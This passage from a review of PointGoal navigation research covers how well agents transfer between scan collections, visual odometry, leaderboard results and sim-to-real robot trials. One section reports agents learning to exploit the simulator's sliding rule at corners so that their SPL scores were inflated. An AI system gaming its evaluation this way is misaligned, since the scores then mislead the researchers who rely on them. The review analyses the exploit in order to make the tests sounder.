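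Savva and colleagues also concluded that only agents with a depth camera transfer well between collections. The score of the agent with both cameras fell by 0.17 from Gibson to Matterport3D, more than that of the agent with depth alone. The colour-only agent's score fell by just 0.06, from 0.46 to 0.40, but in Gibson it had been barely better than a blind agent (0.42), so it had little visual skill to lose.

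The experiments by Ramakrishnan and colleagues give a better test, because their colour agents had learned to use the camera. The table gives validation success rates in percent:

| Trained in | Gibson, depth | Matterport3D, depth | HM3D, depth | Gibson, colour | Matterport3D, colour | HM3D, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality Gibson | 96 | 88 | 93 | 88 | 49 | 77 |
| Matterport3D | 98 | 93 | 96 | 93 | 78 | 84 |
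| All Gibson | 99 | 95 | 98 | 99 | 86 | 94 |
| HM3D | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 92 | 97 |

The first row supports the older conclusion. After training in the high-quality Gibson scans, the colour agent succeeds in 88% of Gibson episodes but only 49% of those in Matterport3D, while the depth agent loses 8 points. But the colour agent trained in HM3D reaches 92% in Matterport3D, 14 points more than the one trained in Matterport3D. Poor transfer is therefore not an inherent weakness of colour cameras. The earlier agents had probably seen too few buildings to learn which differences in appearance don't matter.

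Training in HM3D gave the best result in every column, though it tied for first in one. Partsey and colleagues report that the best agents from the HM3D study succeeded in 100% of test episodes in Gibson, 94% in Matterport3D and 99% in HM3D. The result for each combination of camera and training collection comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little. But the 43-point gap between two colour agents in Matterport3D is too large to be explained by variation between runs.

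Transfer is harder when the agent has to estimate its own position. Partsey and colleagues trained their agent in Gibson under the realistic v2 rules and then ran it in Matterport3D, once with its true position and once with a position estimated from camera images:

| | Gibson success | Matterport3D success | Gibson SoftSPL | Matterport3D SoftSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 99.8% | 94.4% | 0.770 | 0.707 |
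| Estimated position | 96.0% | 79.4% | 0.764 | 0.691 |

The agent loses 5.4 points of success when it is given its true position and 16.6 when its position is estimated. SoftSPL, which gives credit for partial progress, falls by similar amounts in both cases. So the agent still covers most of the distance by a reasonable route, but it more often stops in the wrong place.

Partsey and colleagues conclude that the movement estimator does not transfer well and may need retraining for each collection. The longer routes in Matterport3D could also contribute to the loss, because small errors have more steps to add up. So could the estimator's training, which used only high-quality Gibson scenes, whereas the part that chooses actions had trained in all the Gibson training scenes. Retraining the estimator in Matterport3D and running the same episodes again would show how much of the loss comes from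 unfamiliar surroundings.

### New conditions

In most tests with new buildings, the camera, floor and motors are the same as in training. Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) changed these too in *RobustNav*. They trained agents in 60 simulated apartments without faults, then ran 1,100 PointNav episodes in 15 other apartments with faults added.

Seven of the faults affect the colour camera: dirt or water on the lens, motion blur, poor focus, speckle noise, dim light, a cracked lens, and a field of view cut from 79 to 39.5 degrees. Another four affect movement:

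- **Constant bias:** throughout an episode, steps are 5 to 15 cm too long or too short, and turns are off by 5 to 15 degrees.
- **Random variation:** the length of each step and the angle of each turn vary, with standard deviations of 10 cm and 10 degrees.
- **Drift:** forward steps veer 10 degrees to one side, which puts the agent up to 4.3 cm off course each time.
- **Motor failure:** the agent can turn in only one direction. To turn 30 degrees to the right, it may need 11 left turns.

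Scores fell substantially, especially when several faults occurred together. The agents collided more and often failed to end an episode successfully. Scores fell less for agents that also had an undamaged depth camera.

Damaged images greatly harmed the PointNav agents' performance, even though the agents kept an exact GPS+Compass sensor and could in principle have navigated as blind agents do. They had never learned to ignore the image, which was always reliable in training.

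Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried artificially varying the training images and letting agents adjust to the new conditions for about 166,000 steps without rewards. Both remedies helped, but neither recovered all of the lost performance. They also found that tests on still photographs are a poor guide to how camera faults affect navigation. In a standard image-recognition test, a cracked lens lowered a network's accuracy from 69.8% to 57.7%, and speckle noise lowered it to 7.8%, but the same faults affected the navigating agents differently.

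An agent can handle noise well if it has trained with it, as Partsey and colleagues' agent had. Savva's depth agent had trained on clean images and did noticeably worse with noisy ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore ask researchers not to train on the faults reserved for the test. An agent trained with a cracked lens may do well with one, but its score then doesn't show how well it handles faults that were absent from its training.

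A new robot body is another change that training may not have covered. The Habitat policy that Cai and colleagues tested in 2025 did far worse on a four-legged robot than on a wheeled one. Visual odometry can also depend on the body. Partsey and colleagues expect theirs may need retraining for each robot, because it relies on how far a given command normally moves the camera.

More recent models still have trouble with damaged sensors in related tasks. *NavTrust* (2026) tested seven leading systems that follow instructions in everyday language or search for objects, and found that they performed much worse when the colour images, depth images or instructions were corrupted. It did not test PointNav, where the agent can rely on the goal's exact coordinates, so the drop in performance there may differ in size.

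### Does the agent rely on typical floor plans?

Wijmans and colleagues hypothesize that the DD-PPO agent takes near-shortest paths because it exploits regularities in the layout of homes and offices. For example, a corridor usually leads to several rooms, while a door in a bathroom rarely leads to the rest of the house.

The best evidence that such regularities are useful comes from Li and colleagues' map-based planner. Its SPL in unseen buildings rose when a network predicted which frontiers lead to the goal. Only the predictions about unexplored space had changed, so the training buildings must contain patterns that also hold in new ones. This doesn't prove that DD-PPO learned the same patterns, since it has no separate part that makes such predictions.

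Training in more buildings helped DD-PPO, which also fits the hypothesis, but only loosely. If the extra buildings had mainly taught it more about layouts, its successful paths should have become noticeably shorter. Instead, most of the improvement came from fewer failures, which suggests it got better at handling obstacles and unfamiliar views. However, its paths were already close to the shortest possible, so they couldn't have become much shorter.

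It seems right to treat such expectations as part of generalisation, as long as the claim is limited to buildings in which they hold. No agent can choose well between two unexplored doors without some expectation of what lies behind them. Anderson and colleagues count this as a strength of animals, which bring "substantial prior knowledge" to places they have never seen. One could still object that an agent with such expectations has learned about a certain kind of building and can't navigate in general, which is why the claim needs that limit.

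Such an agent may still reach the goal in an unusual building, but it will take longer. Suppose it has to choose between two doors, one of which leads to a goal 10 m away. Trying the wrong door first adds 6 m. If the agent always corrects its mistakes, its scores depend on how often its first guess is right:

| First guess right | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 100% | 0.93 |
| 50% of the time | 100% | 0.81 |
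| 20% of the time | 100% | 0.70 |

The success rate stays the same even when the agent's expectations about layout mislead it. Comparing SPL in ordinary and unusual buildings would therefore better show how much an agent depends on typical layouts. Moving some doorways within a scan would be an even cleaner test, because the rooms would otherwise look the same.

### What the scenes leave out

Unseen buildings from these collections were selected in the same way as the training buildings. HM3D's scans come from customers of Matterport, a company that sells 3D cameras. According to Ramakrishnan and colleagues, contributors needed an internet connection and a scanner that cost about $3,000, and had to live where the scanner was sold. The collection therefore mostly covers the kinds of property whose owners would pay for such a scan. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that algorithms developed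 with it may work in only some of the world's buildings.

They also rejected many of the scans they received, including scenes with visible people, many closed doors, large outdoor areas, or objects that had moved during scanning. They excluded empty halls, basement storage areas and abandoned warehouses because these offered little to interact with. They also rejected scans with large holes or false surfaces. These defects often result from reflections or difficult lighting, so the selection may favour buildings that are easy for a depth camera to capture.

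The Gibson, Matterport3D and HM3D scores come from static scenes, in which no one walks through the corridor and a chair stays in the same place for the whole episode. Newer platforms such as *SONG* add pedestrians.

HM3D's 1,000 buildings have about 1,920 floors in total, but Habitat's usual rules put the start and goal on the same floor, so an agent can score 100% without climbing stairs.

Outdoor ground is missing as well. *AirPlayground* covers more than the older collections, with 48 urban outdoor scenes and 28 of parks, gardens and other vegetation. But its drones fly at a fixed height, so they don't have to deal with kerbs, mud or slopes. Zhang and colleagues also masked out moving objects when reconstructing the scanned scenes.

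## When the agent must estimate its own position

An agent without GPS+Compass gets the goal's coordinates only once, so every error in judging its own movement persists to the end of the episode, and it stops where it estimates the goal to be. With the sensor, the next reading would correct the error.

Errors in heading do the most damage, because their effect grows with distance. If the agent is wrong about its heading by an angle $\delta$ and still has $R$ metres to go in a straight line, it will look for the goal in a place that is off by

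$$2R\sin(\delta/2)$$

If an agent misjudges a turn by 2 degrees when the goal is 10 m away, its estimate of the goal's position shifts by 0.35 m. That is nearly all of the 0.36 m success threshold under the realistic v2 rules. A 2 cm error in the agent's estimate of its own position shifts the goal estimate by only 2 cm, however far away the goal is.

Small errors also add up, especially when they are all in the same direction. A 7 m route takes at least 28 forward steps. If the agent overestimates each step by 1 cm, it will stop 28 cm short. If its estimates are randomly 1 cm too high or too low, the errors partly cancel and typically leave it about 5 cm off.

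### Good routes that end in the wrong place

Without the position sensor, the agent of Datta and colleagues succeeded in only 9.9% of episodes, although its SoftSPL showed that it usually travelled most of the way. The group also tested several ways of keeping track of position, all with exact movements and a 20 cm threshold:

| How the agent tracks its position | Success | SPL | SoftSPL |
|---|---|---|---|
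| No separate tracking | 9.9% | 0.096 | 0.726 |
| Adds up its own commands | 31.1% | 0.303 | 0.797 |
| Visual odometry | 53.5% | 0.508 | 0.813 |
| Classical mapping program (with its own planner) | 70.8% | 0.478 | 0.584 |
| GPS+Compass | 94.8% | 0.866 | 0.865 |

Adding up commands is called dead reckoning. Because every movement in this experiment was exact, dead reckoning could go wrong only when the agent hit something. It still failed in more than two-thirds of the episodes, since the agent could not recover from even one unnoticed collision. Visual odometry, which estimates movement by comparing camera images, can detect that a step fell short.

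With noisy movements, an agent using dead reckoning succeeded in 2.3% of episodes, one using visual odometry in 6.0%, and one given its true position in 92.4%. Datta's odometry network was fairly accurate over a single step, but its errors accumulated along the route.

### How visual odometry works

The most successful agents on the Habitat tests use the design that Datta's group introduced, with one network for estimating movement and another for choosing actions. In the version by Partsey and colleagues, each step works like this:

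1. The agent carries out an action, and its camera delivers a new colour and depth image.
2. The odometry network receives the new image together with the previous one and extracts features that indicate how the view has changed.
3. It combines these features with 16 numbers that identify the action.
4. It outputs the estimated change in position and heading.
5. The agent uses this estimate to update the goal's coordinates.
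6. The policy receives the updated goal and the depth image, and picks the next action.

Step 5 is the usual goal update, extended to include sideways movement. If the agent has moved $u$ metres forward and $v$ metres to the left, and has turned left by $\varphi$, a goal at $(x, y)$ is now at

$$x' = (x-u)\cos\varphi + (y-v)\sin\varphi, \qquad y' = -(x-u)\sin\varphi + (y-v)\cos\varphi$$

In the bedroom example, the goal starts 5 m ahead and 3 m to the left. Suppose the agent attempts a 25 cm step forward, but its wheels carry it 23 cm forward and 1 cm to the left, and turn it 2 degrees to the left. The goal is now 4.87 m ahead and 2.82 m to the left. An agent that assumes the step went as commanded would calculate 4.75 m and 3.00 m, which is 22 cm off after a single step. The odometry network has to estimate the actual movement and turn from the two images.

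The network learns this from examples. A planner with the full map guides the agent through the training buildings, and the simulator records pairs of successive images along with the action and the true movement. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimated and true movement. The policy is trained separately with the true position, and at test time the odometry estimate replaces GPS+Compass. If the robot moves to a slippery floor, only the odometry network needs retraining, which takes far less computation than retraining the policy.

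The alternative is a single network that learns both to navigate and to track its own position. Grande and colleagues argue that the two goals interfere because better tracking leads to a better policy, which takes the agent to new kinds of views, where its tracking gets worse again. To separate the two, they let the network use the true position during training but penalised it for doing so. It could then learn to navigate first and gradually stop relying on the true position. The agent reached 16.3% on the 2020 public test, about the same as Datta's 15.7%.

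### From 28% to 94%

According to AI Habitat, the winner of the 2020 contest, Occupancy Anticipation, succeeded in 28% of the final test episodes, with an SPL of 0.21. It builds a map and predicts where obstacles are likely to be beyond what the camera sees. Datta's team came second with a 19% success rate and an SPL of 0.15, although its agent had the higher SoftSPL (0.60 against 0.50) and stopped closer to the goal on average (1.82 m against 2.29 m).

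Progress was quick once the public test stayed open after the contest. *Differentiable SLAM-net* (Karkus, Cai and Hsu, 2021) reached 64.5% with a program that builds a map and locates the agent in it, and whose parts all learn together. Then Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation*, reached 71.7% without a map. Their agent also finished the test in 5.8 hours, compared with 37.5 for SLAM-net. On the 2021 test, Partsey's agent reached 94%. Memmel, Bachmann and Zamir (2023), in *Modality-invariant Visual Odometry for Embodied Vision*, later came within a point of that. These are the public test results, with DD-PPO as the organisers' baseline:

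| Agent | Explicit map | Success, 2020 test | SPL, 2020 test | Success, 2021 test | SPL, 2021 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | no | 0.3% | 0.00 | – | – |
| Datta and colleagues | no | 15.7% | 0.12 | – | – |
| Occupancy Anticipation | yes | 29.0% | 0.22 | – | – |
| SLAM-net | yes | 64.5% | 0.38 | 65% | 0.47 |
| Zhao and colleagues | no | 71.7% | 0.53 | 78% | 0.59 |
| Memmel and colleagues | no | – | – | 93% | 0.74 |
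| Partsey and colleagues | no | – | – | 94% | 0.74 |

Partsey and colleagues scored 94% on the 2021 test, 16 points more than Zhao's entry, which scored 78% on the same test. They describe their result as an advance from 71% to 94%, but the 71% comes from the 2020 test.

### What made the estimates better

Partsey's group kept the policy fixed and changed only the odometry network, which makes it easy to see what each change contributed. The table shows results on the Gibson validation episodes:

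| Training pairs | Network | Action as input | Extra image versions | Success | SPL | SoftSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | small | no | no | 64.0% | 0.519 | 0.726 |
| 0.5 million | small | yes | no | 72.1% | 0.575 | 0.734 |
| 0.5 million | small | yes | yes | 77.0% | 0.615 | 0.739 |
| 1.5 million | small | yes | yes | 85.2% | 0.684 | 0.749 |
| 1.5 million | large | yes | yes | 88.0% | 0.706 | 0.755 |
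| 5 million | large | yes | yes | 96.0% | 0.766 | 0.764 |
| True position | – | – | – | 99.8% | 0.798 | 0.770 |

Knowing the action helps because it narrows down the possible movements. After a command to turn left, the agent has almost certainly turned left by about 30 degrees, so the network only has to use the images to estimate the deviation. Zhao and colleagues went further and trained a separate network for each action, which raised success from 68% to 75%. But the action alone is not enough. When Memmel and colleagues gave their network the action but no images, success was 13.3%.

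The extra image versions come from mirroring an image pair or swapping the order of its two images. Mirroring produces a view of a mirror-image house, and either change makes a left turn look like a right turn. During navigation, the network estimates the movement from each version, converts the estimates back to the original direction and averages them. This averaging produced most of the gain.

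Swapping alone made results slightly worse in training (69.5% instead of 72.1%). A likely reason is that swapping adds examples of turns but none of forward steps, since the agent never drives backwards. The average error on forward steps rose from 1.78 to 2.22 cm, while the error on turns hardly changed.

More data had the largest effect, but Partsey's best odometry network needed about 5,000 GPU hours. Memmel's network matched it with 250,000 training pairs, a twentieth of the data, because it started from a network already trained on a large collection of other images. Both agents used the same policy on the 2021 test, so the comparison isolates the odometry.

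Experiments have given conflicting results on whether adding colour images to depth helps. Adding colour raised success from 54% to 61% in Zhao's basic model but lowered it from 93.3% to 88.2% in Memmel's experiments. Memmel and colleagues think that their network memorised the look of the training buildings when it had colour. This may be because their training set was a quarter the size of Zhao's. Both groups found that colour alone did much worse than the best set of inputs.

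A robot's depth camera may also fail. When Memmel's group withheld depth images from an odometry network that had always been trained with both color and depth, success dropped from 88.2% to 26.1%. A version trained with some images missing still reached 60.9%. These results somewhat overstate how well the agent would do with a failed camera, because the navigation policy continued to receive depth images.

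The improvements in accuracy behind these scores look tiny. In Partsey's experiments, success rose from 64% to 80% as the average error per action fell from 2.65 to 1.70 cm in position and from 0.57 to 0.35 degrees in heading.

### Does v2 test navigation or odometry?

When Partsey's policy was given its true position, it almost never failed despite the noise, so nearly all the failures in the other rows of the table came from errors in the position estimate. Zhao's group had earlier run the same test and got a 97% success rate.

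Noise does serious harm when the agent has no sensor for its true position, because the noise pushes the agent off its path and also corrupts its estimate of where the goal is. Grande's agent, which had to track its own position, dropped from 75.1% success to 26.7% under the full v2 rules.

When used to compare agents, v2 is therefore mainly a test of odometry. The policy is identical from the first row of the table to the sixth, but success rises by 32 points while SoftSPL rises by less than 0.04. A paper may report a higher v2 success rate without having improved how its agent finds its way.

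If a robot has to reach a coordinate unaided, knowing where it is is part of navigation, and an excellent route to the wrong spot is a failure. But the strict threshold gives position estimation a lot of weight. The agent with the weakest odometry in Partsey's table stopped 58 cm from the goal on average, which would be close enough for many errands. Under the 1 m threshold of some newer tests, a heading error of 2 degrees over 10 m would use up only about a third of the tolerance.

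An evaluator can separate navigation from position estimation by running every episode twice, once with the agent's own position estimate and once with its true position. The success rate with the true position shows how well the policy navigates, and the difference between the two rates shows how much position errors lower the success rate.

### Could a map still help?

Partsey and colleagues tested whether an agent needs an explicit map, meaning one that its designers built in. Their agent has none, so its 94% success rate is strong evidence that an agent can choose good routes without one. They limit this conclusion to the use of a map for choosing routes. A map might also help the agent work out where it is, and they say there is reason to believe that this matters over long periods.

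This is because their odometry compares only two successive images at a time and cannot correct an error from twenty steps earlier. A mapping program can recognise a corner it has already mapped and, if the corner seems to have moved by 30 cm, adjust its position estimate accordingly.

SLAM-net provides some evidence that a map helps the agent estimate its position. Karkus, Cai and Hsu changed only the localisation method, keeping the same planner and movement controller. The success rate was 32.4% with learned visual odometry and 65.7% with SLAM-net. Their visual odometry was much weaker than Partsey's, though, so the experiment shows that a map can make up for poor odometry but not how much it would add to good odometry.

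In Matterport3D, where routes are longer, Partsey's agent dropped to 79.4%. Training the odometry network further in Matterport3D buildings raised success to 85.6%, while the agent with true position reached 94.4%. Unfamiliar surroundings therefore explain at least 6 points of the original 15-point gap, and the longer routes probably explain much of the rest. Routes in these tests still average only about 7 to 13 m. A robot that patrols a building for an hour would accumulate far more error, and neither Habitat test gives much evidence of whether it could manage without a map.

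### Results from 2025 and 2026

Partsey's 94% was still the highest success rate on the 2021 test when Memmel's group checked the leaderboard in November 2022. AI Habitat had retired the PointNav track by then, and recent work on agents without a position sensor uses other scenes, robots and rules.

The clearest recent result comes from Peng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LoGoPlanner*. Their model looks at a long sequence of past images instead of just two, and the same network estimates the robot's position, reconstructs the surrounding surfaces and plans a path. They tested it in 20 homes and 20 commercial buildings, with goals 4 to 10 m away. For comparison, they ran two older planners, each once with a position estimate from ORB-SLAM3, a classical mapping program, and once with the true position:

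| Planner | Source of position | Success in homes | Success in commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPlanner | ORB-SLAM3 | 41.7% | 53.1% |
| iPlanner | true position | 43.0% | 54.6% |
| ViPlanner | ORB-SLAM3 | 44.0% | 61.3% |
| ViPlanner | true position | 45.0% | 63.7% |
| LoGoPlanner | its own estimate | 57.3% | 67.1% |

LoGoPlanner's percentages are lower than those from 2021, but the tests are too different to compare. Giving the older planners their true position adds only 1 to 2.4 points to their success rates, so most of their failures must have other causes. In Habitat, by contrast, position errors caused nearly all the failures of the best agents. Peng and colleagues point to planners that see only one image at a time and cope badly with clutter. Training LoGoPlanner to estimate its own movement and the goal's current position raised its success rate in homes from 49.5% to 52.4%,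 and training it to reconstruct surfaces as well raised the rate to 57.3%.

The paper's headline improvement of 27.3% over planners given their true position is relative to ViPlanner's success rate in homes. The difference in success rate is 12.3 percentage points.

*OctoNav* (2025), a benchmark that combines several navigation tasks, also withholds position updates in its PointNav task. It gives the start and the goal in the building's own coordinate system, on the grounds that relative coordinates let more error build up during turns. Changing the coordinates can't remove the problem, because the start and goal together contain the same information as a relative goal, and the agent still has to estimate every movement in between. One format may simply be easier for a model to use.

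*DevGRU* (2026) describes point-goal methods as vulnerable to odometry error that accumulates over long indoor routes. Its method divides the route into a series of nearer goals and predicts a correction for each, so that errors do not carry over between them.

Loose stopping rules can also keep position errors from lowering the success rate. In *Macro-Action Topological Navigation under Noisy Localization using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even a program that chose its manoeuvres at random reached 84% of targets in the single-target task. The paper's usual success rate also counted episodes in which the agent gave up, so it adds a "genuine success rate" that counts only deliberate stops at the target. By that measure, the agent with the true position did best, although it also had the advantage of noise-free movement.

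Position errors matter much less in tasks where the agent can see its goal. *ERA* (2026) tested a system that searches for named objects and let its position estimate drift until it was off by an average of 0.96 m and 11.4 degrees at the end of an episode. The system kept 95% of its original success rate because it can still recognise a chair when its coordinates are wrong. In PointNav under v2 rules, an error of 0.96 m is more than two and a half times the success threshold, and nothing visible distinguishes the goal from the floor around it.

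## Whether simulated scores hold on a real robot

Simulated scores can help predict how often a robot will reach its goal and which of two agents will drive it better. One prediction can be right while the other is wrong. If every agent succeeded half as often on the robot as in simulation, an evaluator could still pick the best agent from simulated scores, but an agent that scored 90% in simulation would reach its goal only 45% of the time on the robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between an agent's simulated and real performance the performance gap. Kadian and colleagues were more interested in whether simulation ranks agents correctly, and their experiment remains the main evidence on this for PointNav.

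### One room, in simulation and in reality

Kadian's team placed tall cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 m laboratory room, in three layouts of increasing difficulty. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes, and loaded the scans into Habitat. A LoCoBot then drove five routes in each layout, and a simulated robot of the same size drove the same routes in the scans.

The nine agents all used DD-PPO's network design and had trained for 500 million steps in the 72 high-quality Gibson buildings. They differed in their visual input (depth, colour, or depth that another network estimated from colour) and in the simulator settings during training. Each agent ran every route three times on the robot and three times in simulation, for a total of 405 runs in each setting. The robot runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

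The agents needed GPS+Compass readings as input, so the team mounted a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, on the robot to calculate its position. The average error was 7 cm, compared with 40 cm with the robot's wheel and motion sensors. The experiment therefore tests how well agents find a route when they receive almost exact position data.

To compare the two sets of scores, Kadian and colleagues defined the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). If agent $i$ scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ on the robot, and $\bar s$ and $\bar r$ are the averages over all agents, then

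$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

The SRCC is the Pearson correlation between agents' scores in simulation and their scores on the robot. It is 1 if the robot scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and near 0 if the two have no linear relationship. It applies to a particular combination of simulator, robot, place and group of agents, so a single agent has no SRCC.

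Under the 2019 contest settings, the SRCC was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL. All but one of the agents succeeded in nearly 100% of the simulated runs, while their success rates on the robot differed widely. Each rate comes from 45 runs, so one failure changes it by 2.2 points. With eight agents so close together in simulation, their order depends on a few chance failures. SPL separated the agents better, but ranking by it still put 9 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order.

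### How the agents exploited sliding

The team traced part of the problem to the simulator's sliding rule, which agents had learned to exploit near corners:

1. The agent is touching an obstacle, close to one of its corners.
2. It chooses to move forward, although the obstacle is in the way.
3. The simulator moves it along the surface and past the corner.
4. To calculate SPL, the simulator counts the straight line between the agent's old and new positions as the distance travelled, even though this line passes through the obstacle.

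If the agent slides 15 cm along one side of a box and then 10 cm along the next, it moves 25 cm, but the simulator records only the 18 cm straight line between its start and end points. With enough corners, the recorded path can be shorter than the shortest walkable one. On a real robot, a bump sensor stops the wheels when the robot hits the box, and the agent may keep choosing to move forward without getting anywhere.

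Kadian's results in Gibson buildings show how much agents came to depend on sliding. A depth agent trained with sliding had an SPL of 0.66 when tested with sliding on and 0.35 with it off. The SPL of a depth agent trained without sliding dropped only from 0.68 to 0.59.

### Tuning the simulator

The team then tried 22 simulator settings, with sliding on or off and with eleven levels of movement noise, and looked for the highest SRCC. The best setting had no sliding and no noise. It raised the SRCC to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs from nine to five. These are the SPL scores in the laboratory room:

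| Agent's input | Noise in training | Sliding in training | Robot | Simulation, sliding on | Simulation, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | half | off | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | full | off | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth | none | on | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Estimated depth | half | off | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Estimated depth | full | off | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Estimated depth | none | on | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
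| Colour | half | off | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | full | off | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Colour | none | on | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Simulated SPL differs from SPL on the robot by 0.14 on average with sliding on and by 0.05 with sliding off, so turning sliding off improved the predicted scores as well as the ranking of the agents. The agent that does best on the robot ranks first in simulation with either setting.

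Switching off sliding made the simulator a better test, but not clearly better for training. The colour agent trained with sliding scored 0.61 on the robot, well above the two trained without it. Those two were also trained with noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding.

For each kind of input, training with full noise gave a higher robot score than training with half noise, but adding noise to the simulated test lowered the SRCC. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model did not match the real robot. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), the new rules for the 2020 contest drew on this experiment. The contest used the same noise model and gave agents no position sensor, so the SRCC of 0.875 doesn't apply to its task, PointNav-v2.

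### How far the high correlation reaches

With only nine agents, the correlation of 0.844 is a rough estimate. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.97, and it assumes the agents were independent, but these were closely related. Kadian's team also chose the simulator settings using the same robot runs that they used to measure the improvement, so the new SRCC is probably somewhat too high. Testing new agents in a second room would be fairer.

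The room was easy to simulate, too. The team used cardboard boxes because both the camera and the lidar could detect them, whereas at the lidar's height a table is just four thin legs. Scan quality also affected the SRCC, which fell by 23% when the team removed 5% of the triangles in the scanned surfaces.

The biggest limit for readers of published scores is that the simulated test used a scan of the room where the robot drove, while most published scores come from other buildings. Kadian's nine agents also ran the Gibson validation episodes, and their SPL there correlates with SPL on the robot at 0.74 with sliding on but only 0.24 with sliding off. Turning sliding off, which worked best in the scanned room, thus made Gibson scores a worse guide to this robot. With nine agents, part of that difference may be chance, but a plausible reason is that agents that depend on sliding do badly without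 it in furnished homes and rarely need it in a room with a few boxes.

### Nine runs in an apartment

Partsey and colleagues also did without lidar. Their agent estimated its position by visual odometry. They retrained the agent with the robot's camera position and with scenes from all three large collections, then put it on a LoCoBot without adapting it to real images. The robot drove three routes in an apartment, such as from the kitchen to the couch, three times each.

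It covered 92% of the distance to the goal on average but succeeded only once. The agent avoided obstacles well, and its main difficulty was stopping close enough to the goal. Partsey and colleagues list the final distances, so it is possible to see what other thresholds would have given:

| Success threshold | Successes in nine runs |
|---|---|
| 0.36 m (v2 rules) | 1 |
| 0.395 m | 3 |
| 0.45 m | 4 |
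| 0.70 m | 7 |

An extra 9 cm would have quadrupled the success rate. The agent also took detours, and its SoftSPL was 65%. (The table of individual runs gives 0.71, but those values are path efficiency alone, without the deduction for the remaining distance.)

The 95% interval for one success in nine runs covers a wide range of true success rates, from 0.3% to 48%. An agent with a true rate of 48% would have about a 2.5% chance of succeeding at most once, and an agent with a rate of 0.3% would have about the same chance of succeeding at least once. The interval should be even wider because the nine runs cover only three routes. If another agent succeeded four times in nine runs, that would not be enough to show that it was better.

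Nine runs are enough, however, to show that the robot succeeded much less often than the simulated agent, which reached 94% on the 2021 test. They are too few to show how large the drop was, and they don't show what caused it, because the apartment, the camera and the agent's training all differed from those in the simulated test.

### Does more realistic physics help?

One might expect a simulator with better physics to produce agents that do better on robots. *Rethinking Sim2Real* tested this with the four-legged robot Spot. Some agents trained in a simulator that calculated the forces in the robot's legs 240 times a second. Others trained in one that simply moved the robot's body to wherever the commanded speed would take it. On the real Spot, the manufacturer's own software controlled the legs. The agents drove five routes in an office lobby and in a scan of it, and each row of the table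 covers 15 robot runs:

| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Full physics, in Habitat | 60% | 40% |
| Full physics, in the simulator iGibson | 20% | about 67% |
| Simplified motion, in Habitat | 93% | 100% |
| Simplified motion with noise, in Habitat (two versions) | 80% each | 100% each |

The simplified simulator was much faster, so its agents got about ten times as much experience in less than half the time. They also had no chance to adapt to errors in the simulated leg physics. The result is weak evidence about tasks such as grasping or walking itself, where an agent must learn how forces work.

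The first two rows rank in the opposite order on the robot than in simulation, but the difference is only 6 successes against 10 in 15 runs each. Two equally good agents would have more than a one in four chance of differing by at least this much. The simplified agents' lead over the first row, 15 successes to 6, is far too large to be luck.

Agents trained with full physics also did badly when moved to another simulator. For the small four-legged robot A1, agents trained in Habitat succeeded in 49.8% of episodes there and 22.3% in iGibson. This suggests that an evaluator without a robot could do a simple check by testing an agent in a second simulator. An agent whose score drops sharply there probably relies on details of the first simulator.

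Bono, Poirier and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments*, found that realism did help when it concerned the right thing. Their wheeled robot keeps moving while the agent decides what to do next, so the agent has to anticipate where it will be. From recordings of the robot, they built a simple model of how it speeds up and slows down and added this to Habitat. They compared three agents, with 20 robot runs for each in an office and a success threshold of 20 cm:

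| Agent's commands in training | Its own training simulator | Scan of the office with realistic motion | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed movements | 92.7% | 35% | 15% |
| 28 speed settings, which take effect instantly | 98.0% | 0% | 20% |
| 28 speed settings, with realistic motion | 97.4% | 100% | 40% |

Most papers report the kind of score in the first column, which doesn't indicate that the third agent would do best on the robot. The second column does, but it poorly predicts how often that agent would succeed. The agent succeeded in 8 of 20 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 19% to 64% and rules out a success rate near 100%. The robot runs don't establish the agents' order either, because the difference between 8 successes and 3 or 4 could still be due to chance.

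Bono and colleagues dispute that PointNav is "solved". They compared two systems in the same office. A classical planner that had a map beforehand succeeded in 80% of runs, while their agent, after extra training in a scan of the building, succeeded in 55%. The planner collided much more often, which the success rate doesn't measure.

### Robot results since 2025

Bono's laboratory has since reported much better results. NAVER LABS Europe's *Out of the box robot navigation and spatial AI* describes near-perfect scores on real test episodes in several buildings in France and Korea, for an agent trained only in simulation. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, analysed many episodes on a real robot. According to the laboratory, training with realistic motion taught the agent to predict where it would be next and to correct the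 prediction with its sensors.

The laboratory's article gives neither exact success rates nor a success threshold, so it doesn't show how closely the simulator predicted the robot's scores. The threshold alone can change a score greatly. In Partsey's trial, a threshold of 1 m would have raised the number of successes from one to at least eight.

According to NAVER LABS Europe, some of the early problems arose because the simulator left out safety software that slowed the real robot near obstacles. The agent had trained without this slowdown, so it hesitated at doors and sometimes turned back. After the team added the software to the simulator, the robot drove through doors much more smoothly.

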